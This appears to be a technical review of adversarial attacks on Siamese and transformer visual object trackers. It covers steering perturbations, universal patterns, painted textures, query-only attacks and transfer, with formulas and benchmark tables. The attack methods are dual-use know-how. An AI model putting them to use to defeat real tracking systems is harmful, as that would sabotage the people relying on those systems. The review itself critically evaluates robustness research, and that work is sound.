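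### Steering with twelve directions

For targeted attacks, Nakka and Salzmann give the generator a binary mask as well as the template. The mask marks where the false box should appear. Before tracking starts, the attacker runs the generator 12 times, with the mask in a different direction from the centre each time. The 12 runs take about 96 milliseconds. In every later frame, the attacker works out which way the box should move and adds the stored perturbation closest to that direction. If the 12 directions are evenly spaced, the closest is never more than 15 degrees off.

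Nakka and Salzmann tested two kinds of path on SiamRPN++ with ε = 16. One moves 3 pixels horizontally and 3 vertically in every frame. The other copies the target's real path at a fixed offset of 80 pixels on each axis, which would look more plausible to someone who sees only the tracker's output. The table gives the share of frames in which the box's centre was within 20 pixels of the chosen path, averaged over four directions or offsets.

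| Benchmark | Fixed direction | Offset from the real path |
|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 53.7% | 45.6% |
| VOT2018 | 69.2% | 56.2% |
| UAV123 | 45.2% | 39.9% |

On VOT2018-LT, with a looser limit of 50 pixels and offsets of 150, the averages were 35.3 per cent and about 25 per cent.

The offset results are better evidence that the attack controls the tracker, because the chosen path is always 113 pixels from the target's centre. A tracker that ignored the attack and followed the target would therefore score zero, which SPARK's random paths didn't guarantee. SPARK's targeted success against a ResNet-50 tracker on OTB100 was only 23.8 per cent, but it used fainter perturbations and different paths, so the difference in success doesn't measure how much the stored directions help.

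The fixed-direction scores are harder to interpret because they depend on how one counts the frames after the path leaves the picture. The timings imply that an OTB100 video has about 590 frames on average, over which the path would move about 1,770 pixels on each axis. It would leave a picture 480 pixels high within 160 frames.

The method also controls the direction of each step but not its length. Each perturbation promotes a box four cells away, or about 25 pixels for the example target, while the diagonal path advances by little more than 4 pixels per frame. The attacker can push an overshooting box back in the next frame, but this zigzag may account for some of the misses. To follow an offset path, the attacker also has to know where the real target is in every frame, which on live video would mean running a second tracker on the clean frames.

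In *Universal, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Visual Object Trackers* (2022), Nakka and Salzmann varied the number of stored directions. On OTB100 offset paths, the hit rate against SiamRPN++ with a MobileNet backbone was 27.3 per cent with four directions, 30.8 with eight, 54.4 with twelve and 39.3 with 23. The rate barely rose from four to eight directions and fell from twelve to 23, so finer angles alone cannot explain the pattern. For two other trackers, the rate also peaked at about twelve but fell much less at 23.

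### When the perturbation sits on the object

Chen and colleagues alter the template, and Nakka and Salzmann alter the search regions. Both attacks create a mismatch between the two images the tracker compares. An attacker who paints the object itself loses this advantage, because the paint appears in both images.

*STA* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) changes the texture of a computer-rendered 3D object, such as a car, but not its shape. It optimises the texture over many random distances, viewing angles and lighting conditions, so that one texture should work throughout a video. The attacker would not need access to the video, but would have to alter the object's surface before filming starts.

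The difficulty is that the tracker learns the painted car as its target and then looks for a painted car. In SiamFC, if the object looks the same in both pictures, its score is

φ(x)·φ(x) = ‖φ(x)‖²,

apart from a constant. A squared length is never negative, so the attacker cannot turn the target's features against themselves. The texture can only make the features weaker, or make them change more as the view changes.

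SiamRPN and its successors are easier to attack in this way. They pass the template's features and the search region's features through different layers before correlating them, so the two sets of features can differ even when the images are identical. Wu and colleagues reduced the score of a car in DaSiamRPN from 0.99 to about 0.1. With a score that low, the tracker's bias towards the centre can determine which location it selects. With the weights of the SiamRPN++ sample program, a background patch at the centre with a score of 0 beats a target with a score of 0.1 once the target is three cells away.

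The main test was a 60-frame video of a car crossing a bridge and passing behind five columns. The table gives each tracker's average IoU over the video, with a texture optimised for that tracker.

| Tracker | Original car | Random texture | STA texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 82.8% | 83.4% | 17.4% |
| SiamVGG | 87.0% | 86.3% | 59.4% |
| DaSiamRPN | 59.0% | 56.7% | 13.7% |

SiamFC and DaSiamRPN lost the car at the first column. SiamVGG, which uses SiamFC's design with a deeper network, lost accuracy at every column but recovered each time. Wu and colleagues then rendered the scene from an angle where no column hid the car. SiamFC followed the painted car to the end, but DaSiamRPN still lost it. This result is consistent with the explanation based on separate layers, although the two trackers also differ in other ways.

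Wu and colleagues also optimised one texture against all three trackers and report that it fooled them all, although SiamVGG still mostly followed the car, with an average IoU of 76.7 per cent. The textures were plainly visible as coloured spots or waves. The result applies only to rendered scenes because Wu and colleagues never painted a real object.

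## One perturbation for every video

One-shot attacks still compute a new perturbation for each video. With a universal perturbation, the attacker instead trains a single pattern in advance and adds it unchanged to any video, whatever the target is.

Researchers had already found such patterns for image classifiers, but trackers looked harder to fool this way. A classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, so a pattern that pushes one photograph of a dog out of the class "dog" may do the same to others. A tracker has no fixed classes, so a pedestrian can be the target in one video and background in the next. Nakka and Salzmann point out that the objects in the test videos also do not overlap with those in the training videos. Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks*, add that most universal perturbations were designed for networks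 with one input image, whereas a Siamese tracker takes two. The perturbations in SPARK's pilot study had also quickly lost their effect, even within a single video.

### What all the videos share

A tracker uses the same weights and matching operation on every video, even though the target changes. *Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Single Object Tracking* calls this matching of features between the template and search image the essence of tracking.

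A simplified calculation shows how an attacker can use it. Let φ(z) be the template's features and φ(x) the features at some position in the search region. Suppose that a pattern δ added to the template shifts its features by about a, and a pattern p added to the search region shifts the features there by about b, whatever the images underneath. The score at that position becomes

(φ(z) + a)·(φ(x) + b) = φ(z)·φ(x) + φ(z)·b + a·φ(x) + a·b.

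The first term is the clean score, and the next two depend on the video. The last term, a·b, does not depend on the target or the scene. If the attacker trains δ and p so that a·b is large, it adds the same large amount to the score at the position under p in every video. Real networks do not add features this neatly, so a and b vary somewhat with the image.

An attacker who leaves the template clean can use only φ(z)·b, so b must resemble almost any target. Consistent with this, Nakka and Salzmann saw an object-like patch at the position of the false box when they displayed the patterns from their one-shot generator.

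They also found that the generator produced nearly the same pattern whatever template it received, so they computed one perturbation from the first video of OTB100 and used it on every video. With changes of at most 8 units per colour value, it reduced the precision of SiamCAR, a Siamese tracker without anchors, from 90.8 to 37.4 per cent. Perturbations computed from each video's own template reduced it to 37.7 per cent. Without the shift loss, which promotes the false box, the universal pattern reduced precision only to 77.0 per cent, compared with 59.9 per cent for the individual ones. An attack seems to need some information about the target to hide it, but not to draw the tracker to a false box.

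Most universal attacks train the pattern directly instead of using a generator. In Li and colleagues' version, the attacker solves

minimise over δ and p: E₍z,x,b₎ [ L( y(b), f( A(x, p, b), z + δ ) ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε₁ and ‖p‖ ≤ ε₂.

Here f is the tracker, A adds the pattern p to the search region x at the box b, and y(b) is the output that a correct tracker would give if the target were at b. The loss L measures how far the tracker's output is from the false output y(b), and E averages this loss over template and search pairs from many videos. A frame-by-frame attack solves a similar problem for one pair at a time.

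### Li and colleagues' fake target

Li and colleagues trained their attack on SiamFC++, another anchor-free Siamese tracker. At every position, the tracker predicts a target-versus-background score, the distances to the four edges of the bounding box, and an estimate of the box's quality.

The attacker adds a translucent 127 by 127 pixel pattern to the template and a small translucent patch, called the fake target, to each search region. Both are the same for every video.

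Each training step draws two frames from the same video, one for the template and one for the search region. The patch is placed up to 64 pixels from the real target's centre. Positions inside the patch's box count as target, and all others, including those on the real target, count as background. The gradient steps change only the two patterns. The training penalises the patterns' squared size instead of enforcing the limits in the formula, so neither pattern has a strict maximum size.

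The attacker adds δ to the template once, then places the patch in each frame where they want the tracker's box to go. The tracker puts its box on the patch and centres the next search region there, so the attacker can move the patch a little further. This takes one addition per frame, and SiamFC++ ran at 58 frames per second with or without the attack.

In the main tests, the fake box moved alongside the real target, with a 2-pixel gap between their adjacent edges. The table gives average overlaps.

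| Benchmark | Clean tracker with target | Attacked tracker with target | Attacked tracker with fake target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 0.642 | 0.063 | 0.759 |
| GOT-10k validation | 0.760 | 0.153 | 0.840 |
| LaSOT | 0.525 | 0.069 | 0.691 |

The attacked tracker's predictions overlapped the fake target more than the clean tracker's predictions had overlapped the real one. A likely reason is that the patch never turns, deforms or passes behind anything.

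Li and colleagues also report a background rate, which SPARK's results lacked. After one training step, when the patterns had changed each colour value by at most 0.1, the tracker's overlap with the fake path on GOT-10k was 0.14. The attack therefore accounts for most of the 0.840 overlap.

A path that moved 3 pixels along each axis per frame worked equally well, with an overlap of 0.845, and the attacker can set such a path without knowing where the target is. The GOT-10k validation videos average about 117 frames, so the path covers about 350 pixels along each axis on average.

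On OTB100, the box's centre was within 20 pixels of the chosen path in 79.5 per cent of frames. Li and colleagues compare this with 69.2 per cent for Nakka and Salzmann's one-shot attack, but that number matches Nakka and Salzmann's result on VOT2018; their OTB100 result for a fixed direction was 53.7 per cent. The trackers and paths also differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method steers better. One clear advantage of Li and colleagues' attack is that the patch sets the length of each step as well as its direction.

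### Does the attack need the template?

Li and colleagues tested each half of the trained pair separately. On GOT-10k, the template pattern alone gave an overlap of 0.156 with the fake target and the patch alone gave 0.160, both close to the background rate. The two together gave 0.840. This would be expected if most of the effect comes from the shared term a·b, which is zero when either pattern is missing.

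However, the two patterns were trained to work together, so each may do worse alone than a pattern trained to work alone. Li and colleagues' baseline suggests this is the case. Its opaque patch, trained with a clean template and pasted over the scene, reached an overlap of 0.78 with the fake path. An attacker who can't alter the template can still steer the tracker with a conspicuous patch.

Replacing both patterns with strong Gaussian noise (standard deviation of 50 units) lowered the overlap with the real target only from 0.760 to 0.740. The attacker does not need annotated videos. When Li and colleagues used SiamFC++'s own predictions as training labels, the overlap with the fake path barely changed on GOT-10k (0.833), though it fell from 0.691 to 0.646 on LaSOT.

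The trained patterns also worked to some extent on trackers not used in training. On OTB100, precision fell from 87.6 to 64.3 per cent for SiamRPN, from 87.9 to 55.6 for SiamRPN++ and from 90.2 to 28.2 for Ocean. Steering an unfamiliar tracker along a fake path was again harder than making it lose its target. Li and colleagues report no steering results for these three trackers, but for SiamFC++ with an AlexNet backbone, the overlap with the fake path was only 0.327.

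Nakka and Salzmann's universal attack steers the tracker without altering the template. It works like their one-shot version, except that all twelve stored patterns come from one arbitrary template. With changes of up to 16 units and a target path in a fixed direction, SiamRPN++ with a MobileNet backbone stayed within 20 pixels of the path in 52.1 per cent of OTB100 frames, while a version of Ocean that updates itself did so in only 12.8 per cent. The attacker had trained the generator on a different version of SiamRPN++, so these scores reflect a change of tracker as well as the use of one pattern for all videos.

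### The shuffle attack

*Efficient Universal Shuffle Attack for Visual Object Tracking* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents an untargeted attack that trains on very few frames. It finds a pattern δ that maximises a loss over search regions from many videos while changing each colour value by at most 16 units. The paper defines δ as a change to the search regions, but its poster describes adding δ to both template and search frames.

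The loss has three parts:

L = L_f + 0.9·L_c + 0.7·L_d.

L_f turns the search region's features away from their clean direction, and L_c lowers the confidence of every candidate. L_d shrinks the boxes and is meant to push them in one given direction.

The attack first chooses its training videos. It computes the gradient of the loss for each video using the template and the first search region, then keeps the videos with the largest gradients, on the assumption that these are the most sensitive to perturbation. Liu and colleagues call this the greedy-gradient strategy. It ranks each video separately and does not check whether the chosen videos complement one another.

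The attack then shuffles the chosen videos into 50 random orders. For each order, it starts with an empty pattern, draws one random frame from each video and takes one gradient step of 0.9 units per frame. Early frames affect the gradients at later ones, so different orders produce different patterns. The attack keeps the pattern from the order with the highest total loss, but it sums that loss while the pattern is still changing, so the pattern it keeps is not necessarily the one that would do best in a fresh test.

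The table shows the results on OTB100, which Liu and colleagues call OTB2015.

| Tracker | Success, clean | Success, attacked | Precision, clean | Precision, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN | 66.8% | 20.2% | 87.6% | 26.7% |
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 69.6% | 23.6% | 90.5% | 32.7% |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNetV2) | 65.8% | 18.3% | 86.4% | 25.9% |
| SiamMask | 64.7% | 22.5% | 83.9% | 34.9% |

SiamMask kept a precision of 65.0 per cent under the one-shot template attack but was not robust to the universal perturbation. The perturbation also remains effective when a benchmark restarts the tracker with a new template.

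These results may overstate how well the pattern works on new videos. Liu and colleagues report that training on a tenth of the videos, just 10 frames, was enough to lower precision by 35 per cent. Since the attack uses one frame per video, this implies a pool of 100 videos, the size of OTB100. The paper does not give the sampling rate for the main results, but if it was 1, the attack trained on every test video.

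The result with 10 frames is better evidence for universality, because at least 90 of the 100 videos would have been absent from training. Its perturbation is also smaller, because ten steps of 0.9 units can change a colour value by at most 9 units, which is below the limit of 16. Some of the extra damage at higher sampling rates may therefore come from a larger perturbation rather than more varied training.

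Choosing videos by gradient lowered precision by at least 5.8 per cent more than choosing them at random. The results for the three losses are harder to explain. Against SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, each loss alone reduced success to between 38.4 and 40.0 per cent. Adding L_c or L_d to L_f reduced it only slightly further, to 37.1 and 36.2 per cent respectively, but all three together reduced it to 23.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues did not report a result for L_c and L_d without L_f, the feature loss, so it is unclear whether L_f is needed.

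### Low-frequency noise

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that describe large areas of light and dark to fine ones that describe edges and texture. *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking* (Hou, Bao and colleagues, 2025) builds its perturbation from only the broad waves.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *An Adversarial Detection Method Based on Tracking Performance Difference of Frequency Bands* that low frequencies contribute most to tracking performance, while ordinary adversarial noise lies mainly in the middle and high frequencies. Low-frequency noise therefore disturbs the part of the image that trackers rely on most. It should also survive JPEG compression better, since compression mostly discards fine detail.

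Restricting the frequencies also makes the search easier for an attacker without access to gradients. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2019) proposed this for image classifiers to reduce the number of queries to the model. A crop of 255 by 255 pixels has about 65,000 wave coefficients per colour channel, but an attacker who uses only the lowest 32 frequencies in each direction has to search about 1,000.

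Hou and colleagues' attack does not need gradients, a trained generator or later frames. It tries samples of low-frequency noise on the tracker and uses the tracker's responses to guide the search. It takes 51 to 156 milliseconds per frame, so despite its name it does not seem to be a universal perturbation in the sense of one fixed pattern for every video.

Hou and colleagues tested two transformer trackers, TrTr and GRM, alongside SiamRPN++ and the discriminative tracker DiMP. The OTB100 results are as follows.

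| Tracker | Success, clean | Success, attacked | Precision, clean | Precision, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.695 | 0.163 | 90.5% | 19.1% |
| DiMP | 0.671 | 0.257 | 86.9% | 36.0% |
| TrTr | 0.683 | 0.160 | 88.7% | 21.9% |
| GRM | 0.701 | 0.165 | 90.8% | 22.6% |

The transformer trackers' performance fell as far as SiamRPN++'s. On LaSOT's longer videos, GRM's precision dropped from 81.6 to 7.6 per cent. Replacing correlation with attention gave no visible protection against this noise.

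The attack is more effective when the attacker's hardware can run queries faster. In a test on several devices, the tracker's success score under attack was 0.423 when the attack ran on a Raspberry Pi's processor and 0.216 when it ran on a laptop's.

### Paying with visibility

A fixed pattern has to work in any scene, so it usually needs to be stronger than one computed for a single frame. Li and colleagues measured the fake target's effect on tracking in GOT-10k videos at several stages of training, and used structural similarity (SSIM) to measure how visible it was at each stage.

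| Training steps | Overlap with target | Overlap with fake target | SSIM, template | SSIM, patch area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 128 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 256 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 512 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The attack had almost no effect until the patch was plainly visible. Li and colleagues say this may arouse suspicion and call it the main limitation of their work. They reduced the problem by spreading a faint change in brightness over the whole search region and confining the colour changes to a small patch. This raised the similarity in the patch area to 0.78 but lowered the overlap with the fake target from 0.840 to 0.682.

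Universality alone does not explain why the patch has to be so strong. Nakka and Salzmann's universal pattern worked with changes of at most 8 units, but it covered the whole search region. Li and colleagues' patch has to draw the tracker away from the real target while covering only a small area, about 1 per cent of the search region for the 32 by 32 pixel version. A limit of 8 units is still large compared with the changes made by the Cooling-Shrinking Attack, which averaged about 1 unit on its example image. Hou and colleagues' noise is more visible than FAN's, as measured by structural similarity. Their noise scores 0.85 to 0.88 on OTB100, while Li and colleagues report 0.92 for FAN, although the measurements may cover different areas of the image.

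A universal perturbation hardly slows the tracker. SiamCAR ran at 70.2 frames per second under Nakka and Salzmann's universal attack, compared with 71.2 without it, while the Cooling-Shrinking Attack on both template and search regions cut its speed to 15.6. Jia and colleagues also trained a universal version of RTAA to avoid slowing the tracker. The attacker still has to align the perturbation with the search region in every frame, as with a one-shot pattern.

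*Adversarial Tracking* (2026) also reports that a universal perturbation was generally less effective than perturbations made for each image, in this case against systems that track many objects at once in driving videos. The universal perturbation mostly created false detections of birds or chairs, depending on the detector, which a system that tracks only vehicles would often filter out. A single-object tracker cannot filter out a fake target this way because it does not assign a category to the object it follows.

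## Attacks that only query the tracker

An attacker who sees only the tracker's output boxes is carrying out what *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, calls a decision-based query attack. The attacker looks for the smallest change that still achieves the goal:

minimise D(x, x*) subject to Ω(f(x*), y) = 1.

D is the distance between the original input x and the altered input x*, f is the model, y is the correct label, and Ω equals 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails.

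A tracker outputs a box with four coordinates, and even a faint perturbation may shift it by a pixel or two. The attacker can therefore rank perturbations by how much they shift the box, long before any of them makes the tracker lose its target. With an image classifier, the attacker learns very little from most queries, because most small changes leave the label the same.

### How the IoU attack searches for noise

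Jia, Song and colleagues (2021), in *IoU Attack*, built a search on this feedback. They are the same four researchers who developed RTAA.

For every frame after the first, the attack runs the tracker on the clean frame and records the predicted box. It also creates an image H by adding heavy random noise to the frame, enough to move the tracker's box a long way. Because the noise in H would be obvious, the attack starts at or near the clean frame and moves gradually towards H, searching for an image that disturbs the tracker with less noise.

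Each iteration has two steps. The first changes the noise without increasing it. The attack draws random patterns η and keeps those that leave the current image Iₖ equally far from the starting image I₀:

d(I₀, Iₖ + η) = d(I₀, Iₖ).

The tracker processes each of these candidate images, and the attack chooses the one with the lowest score

S = λ·IoU(B, Bₜ) + (1 − λ)·IoU(B, Bₜ₋₁).

Here B is the tracker's box on the candidate image, Bₜ is its box on the clean current frame, and Bₜ₋₁ is its clean box from the previous frame. The weight λ balances the two overlaps.

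The second step adds noise by moving the chosen image a little towards H:

Iₖ₊₁ = (Iₖ + η) + ε·ψ(H, Iₖ + η),

where ψ gives the direction towards H and ε the length of the step. The attack adjusts ε so that the score falls, which takes further queries.

Suppose a target of 60 by 40 pixels has moved 6 pixels to the right since the previous frame, and λ is 0.5. Three candidate images with equally strong noise produce these boxes:

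| Box on the noisy image | IoU with clean box | IoU with previous box | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the clean box | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 12 pixels further left | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 9 pixels further right | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The attack would choose the second candidate if it used only overlap with the clean box, but that candidate moves the box back towards the target's old position. Using the combined score, it chooses the third, which pushes the box ahead of the target. If the step towards H then moves the box another 3 pixels to the right, the two overlaps fall to 0.67 and 0.54, and the score falls to 0.60.

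The attack repeats this until the score falls below a threshold or the noise reaches its limit. It then multiplies the noise by a factor α and adds the result to the next frame as the starting point for the next search.

In the first iteration of the published pseudocode, the current image is identical to the starting image, so only an empty pattern can keep the distance unchanged. The working code presumably takes a step towards H first. The pseudocode also adds the inherited noise to the starting image before measuring the new noise, so the limit may not cover the total noise.

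IoU measures how far the box has moved but not in which direction, so the attack can't steer the tracker toward a chosen point. An attacker could presumably do this by replacing IoU with the distance to that point, but Jia and colleagues tested only the untargeted version.

### What the IoU attack did to three trackers

Jia and colleagues tested SiamRPN++, DiMP and LTMU, a long-term tracker with a module that guides when it updates. They also added random noise at the same level as the attack's.

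| | SiamRPN++ | DiMP | LTMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per frame | 21.2 | 31.4 | 54.2 |
| VOT2018 expected average overlap, clean | 0.413 | 0.427 | 0.195 |
| With random noise | 0.301 | 0.363 | 0.178 |
| With IoU attack | 0.129 | 0.248 | 0.120 |
| OTB100 success, clean | 0.695 | 0.671 | 0.672 |
| With random noise | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.622 |
| With IoU attack | 0.499 | 0.592 | 0.517 |

On VOT2018, SiamRPN++ failed 51 times on clean video, 78 times with random noise and 250 times under attack. Judging from its failure scores, the videos contain about 21,000 frames, so it failed about once every 85 frames under attack. DiMP's failures rose from 31 to 85 under attack. The attack's search clearly adds to the effect of noise, although random noise alone accounts for about 40 per cent of SiamRPN++'s loss of expected average overlap.

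The losses on OTB100 were moderate. Precision fell from 90.5 to 64.4 per cent for SiamRPN++, from 87.2 to 71.2 for LTMU and only from 86.9 to 79.1 for DiMP. On NFS30, a benchmark of 100 videos, the attack lowered success by 22.6 per cent for SiamRPN++, 11.2 per cent for DiMP and 26.8 per cent for LTMU. On the long videos of VOT2018-LT, SiamRPN++ and DiMP each lost about 27 per cent of their F-score, while LTMU lost 14.8 per cent.

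The attack by Jia and colleagues substantially reduces tracking performance using only the tracker's output boxes. In their own comparison on SiamRPN++, it lowered OTB100 success by 19.6 points, about half the 37.2-point drop from the Cooling-Shrinking Attack, which uses gradients in training. They nevertheless describe their attack as slightly weaker.

Most of the damage comes from searching each frame, and the two features designed for video add less. The full attack reduced SiamRPN++'s expected average overlap on VOT2018 to 0.129. The score was 0.149 when the attack did not use overlap with the previous box, and 0.134 when it did not carry over noise from earlier frames. The difference was larger for LTMU, which scored 0.147 and 0.150 under the two reduced versions and 0.120 under the full attack.

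The size of the perturbation is harder to judge. Jia and colleagues measure it by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, and plot results for norms up to about 6,000. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a norm of 6,000 spread evenly over a 640 by 480 pixel frame would change each colour value by about 6.

The attack needs no scores or candidate boxes, so Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues could later apply it to transformer trackers that output only one box.

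### Fitting the queries between two frames

SiamRPN++ would have to process each query in 1.6 milliseconds to fit 21.2 queries into the 33 milliseconds between frames of live video. For LTMU, the limit would be 0.6 milliseconds. SiamRPN++ took about 13 milliseconds per frame in the speed test that accompanied RTAA, so 21 consecutive queries would take about 280 milliseconds.

Hou and colleagues' low-frequency attack also relies on queries. In *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking*, they timed it against the IoU attack. Of the low-frequency attack's two modes, one appears to generate noise during the attack and the other to prepare it in advance. The table gives the time per frame and, for the two modes, the tracker's expected average overlap under attack.

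| | SiamRPN++ | DiMP | TrTr | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, IoU attack | 150 ms | 212 ms | 611 ms | 649 ms |
| Time, noise generated during attack | 128 ms | 143 ms | 156 ms | 134 ms |
| Time, noise prepared in advance | 56 ms | 51 ms | 62 ms | 53 ms |
| Overlap, noise generated during attack | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Overlap, noise prepared in advance | 0.077 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.071 |

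None of these attacks would keep up with live video at 30 frames per second. The IoU attack would fall four or five frames behind for every frame it processed on SiamRPN++, and almost 20 on GRM. The fastest version of the low-frequency attack could handle just under 20 frames per second. An attacker using it could keep up by perturbing every second frame, but would still have to delay those frames by about 50 milliseconds.

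Hou and colleagues' attack degraded tracking far more than the IoU attack did. SiamRPN++ failed 1,247 times on VOT2018, or about once every 17 frames, and DiMP failed 941 times. On UAV123, success fell from 0.605 to 0.165 for SiamRPN++ and from 0.701 to 0.184 for GRM. But the perturbed frames had a structural similarity of only about 0.86, and the comparison with the IoU attack doesn't include perturbation sizes. Some of the advantage may come from stronger noise rather than a better search.

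More queries helped the attack only up to a point. In the test on several devices, the attack could make 35 queries on the Raspberry Pi's processor and 90 on the laptop's, where it did more damage. With noise prepared in advance, it could make 166 queries on the laptop, but the tracker's success score was 0.221, slightly higher than the 0.216 after 90 queries.

### DIMBA changes only the first frame

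An attacker can avoid the deadline by working on stored video. *DIMBA* (Yin, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) alters only the first frame and queries the tracker to see how it then performs on the rest of the video. It starts with heavy noise and removes as much as it can, whereas the IoU attack builds up noise gradually.

The attack first prepares a set of heavily altered first frames. Some contain visually prominent parts of frames from other videos. For the others, the attack tries 15 random directions at each of up to 128 noise levels and follows those that hurt tracking most. The maximum change is 64 units per colour value, a quarter of the full range.

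DIMBA's second stage divides the frame into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. A network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the patch that matters least to the attack. DIMBA removes the noise from that patch, then repeats this until the attack weakens too much. The network's reward is higher when the tracker still performs badly after a removal.

The last stage reduces the remaining noise. Let g(φ) be the smallest amount of noise in direction φ that keeps the attack effective. DIMBA estimates how to change φ by trying K random directions u:

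∇g(φ) ≈ (1/K) Σ sign(g(φ + ρ·u) − g(φ))·u,

where ρ is a small step. It needs only the sign of each difference, which is cheaper to find than the exact value. With K set to 100 and 60 rounds, this still requires about 6,000 comparisons for each altered frame it refines.

The table compares the two attacks as Yin and colleagues ran them. PrDiMP is a successor to DiMP.

| Tracker | OTB100 success, clean | IoU attack | DIMBA | VOT2018 expected average overlap, clean | IoU attack | DIMBA |
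|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 69.6% | 49.6% | 48.1% | 0.415 | 0.129 | 0.121 |
| DaSiamRPN | 65.8% | 53.2% | 56.7% | 0.382 | 0.124 | 0.159 |
| PrDiMP | 69.5% | 46.5% | 44.5% | 0.442 | 0.275 | 0.311 |
| TrTr | 71.5% | 56.3% | 54.2% | 0.493 | 0.336 | 0.343 |

The results are close, although DIMBA alters far fewer frames. Chen and colleagues' one-shot attack also alters only the first frame, but it uses gradients. It reduced SiamRPN++'s success to 25.2 per cent in the same comparison, so knowing the gradients more than doubled the loss in success.

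The large noise limit weakens the case for DIMBA. In a separate test on PrDiMP, success fell from 0.695 to 0.587 with a limit of 16 units, 0.504 with 40 and 0.511 with 64. Yin and colleagues later gave the limit as 8 units but reported the same percentage improvements over the IoU attack on VOT2018, so the strength of the noise in the main results is unclear.

DIMBA's claim to save queries is also uncertain. Yin and colleagues report these averages for SiamRPN++:

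| Benchmark | IoU attack | DIMBA |
|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | 81,460 | 43,295 |
| UAV123 | 129,802 | 108,901 |
| LaSOT | 228,570 | 186,285 |
| VOT2018 | 96,890 | 98,792 |

DIMBA needed about half as many queries as the IoU attack on OTB100 but slightly more on VOT2018. An OTB100 video has about 590 frames, so 81,460 queries per video would be about 138 per frame for the IoU attack, while Jia and colleagues reported 21.2.

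The two attacks may also count queries differently. One query in the IoU attack processes one frame, whereas DIMBA's algorithm measures the tracker's performance by running it over the whole video. If all 43,295 queries were full runs, the tracker would process about 25 million frames per video, which at 75 frames per second would take almost four days for each of the 100 videos. That seems unlikely. If the figure counts individual frames, it covers only about 73 full runs, too few for the search that Yin and colleagues describe.

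### Every query changes the tracker

The IoU attack's search assumes that the tracker starts from the same state for every candidate image. A live tracker would process each query as a new frame. If the first candidate image moved the box 9 pixels to the right, the tracker would centre its next search region on the moved box, and its bias towards central boxes would shift too. The second image's score would then depend partly on the first image. After 21 queries, the box might have drifted even though the attacker had found no useful pattern.

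The attacker therefore needs to restore the tracker after each query. For SiamRPN++, the attacker resets the position and size of the last box. During a query, DiMP may also update its classifier, and MixFormer may replace an online template. ROMTrack passes template features from every layer into the next frame. Restoring all this requires access to the tracker's memory, which is much more access than an attacker needs to see its boxes.

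If the tracker is sealed inside a device, an attacker who can restart it and replay the video up to the current frame can still run the attack, but more slowly. On a 590-frame video with 21.2 queries per frame, the attack on SiamRPN++ would need about 12,500 tracker runs with an instant reset. Replaying the video before every query would raise that to about 3.7 million runs, which would take almost 14 hours at 75 frames per second. Restarting the tracker just before the current frame would be faster, but would give it a new template.

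The attacker could instead query a private copy and send only the finished frame to the live tracker. Several copies could process the candidates of one iteration in parallel to save time, although the iterations must still run in sequence. Each copy must receive the same first box and perturbed frames as the live tracker, or its state will gradually diverge. An attacker who can inspect the copy's weights could compute gradients and wouldn't need a query attack. The IoU attack is therefore most useful against software that an attacker can run and reset but not inspect, or against an online service that accepts a frame together with the previous box.

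DIMBA only needs to restart the tracker from the first frame in the ordinary way, but it requires the rest of the video before it can choose its perturbation. So an attacker could use it to alter a recording before someone analyses it, but not a live stream.

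## Perturbations transferred from one tracker to another

An attacker who can neither inspect a tracker nor query it has to rely on a transfer attack. To test one, researchers run the attacked tracker, B, on clean video, on video with a perturbation computed on the source tracker, A, and on video with a perturbation computed on B itself. The three scores give a simple ratio:

transfer ratio = (B's loss under A's perturbation) / (B's loss under its own perturbation).

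A ratio of 1 means the perturbation harms B as much as one made with access to B, and a ratio of 0 means it has no effect on B. A fourth run, with random noise of the same size, would show how much damage a perturbation does without being optimized. Most transfer experiments leave out at least one of these runs.

### SPARK across three backbones

Guo and colleagues computed SPARK perturbations on three versions of SiamRPN++ with different backbones and tested each perturbation on the other two versions. The table gives the drop in precision on OTB100, in percentage points. The last row, taken from their main comparison, gives the drop caused by FGSM's single-step update when it uses the attacked tracker's own gradients.

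| Perturbation computed on | AlexNet attacked | MobileNetV2 attacked | ResNet-50 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.9 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 54.1 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5 | 16.1 | 29.8 |
| Attacked tracker, FGSM only | 8.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The transfer ratio is 0.30 from ResNet-50 to MobileNetV2 and between 0.04 and 0.13 for the other five pairs. Guo and colleagues call the 16.1-point drop "a huge performance degradation", but it is the only transferred result that beats FGSM, the weakest attack they compared on the AlexNet tracker.

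Perturbations made on the ResNet-50 tracker transferred better than those made on the MobileNetV2 tracker, although SPARK's direct attacks on the two used perturbations of almost the same average size (1.67 and 1.66 units). The ResNet-50 tracker was also the hardest to attack with perturbations made on other trackers. With only three trackers tested, these results may have more to do with the particular networks than with their depth.

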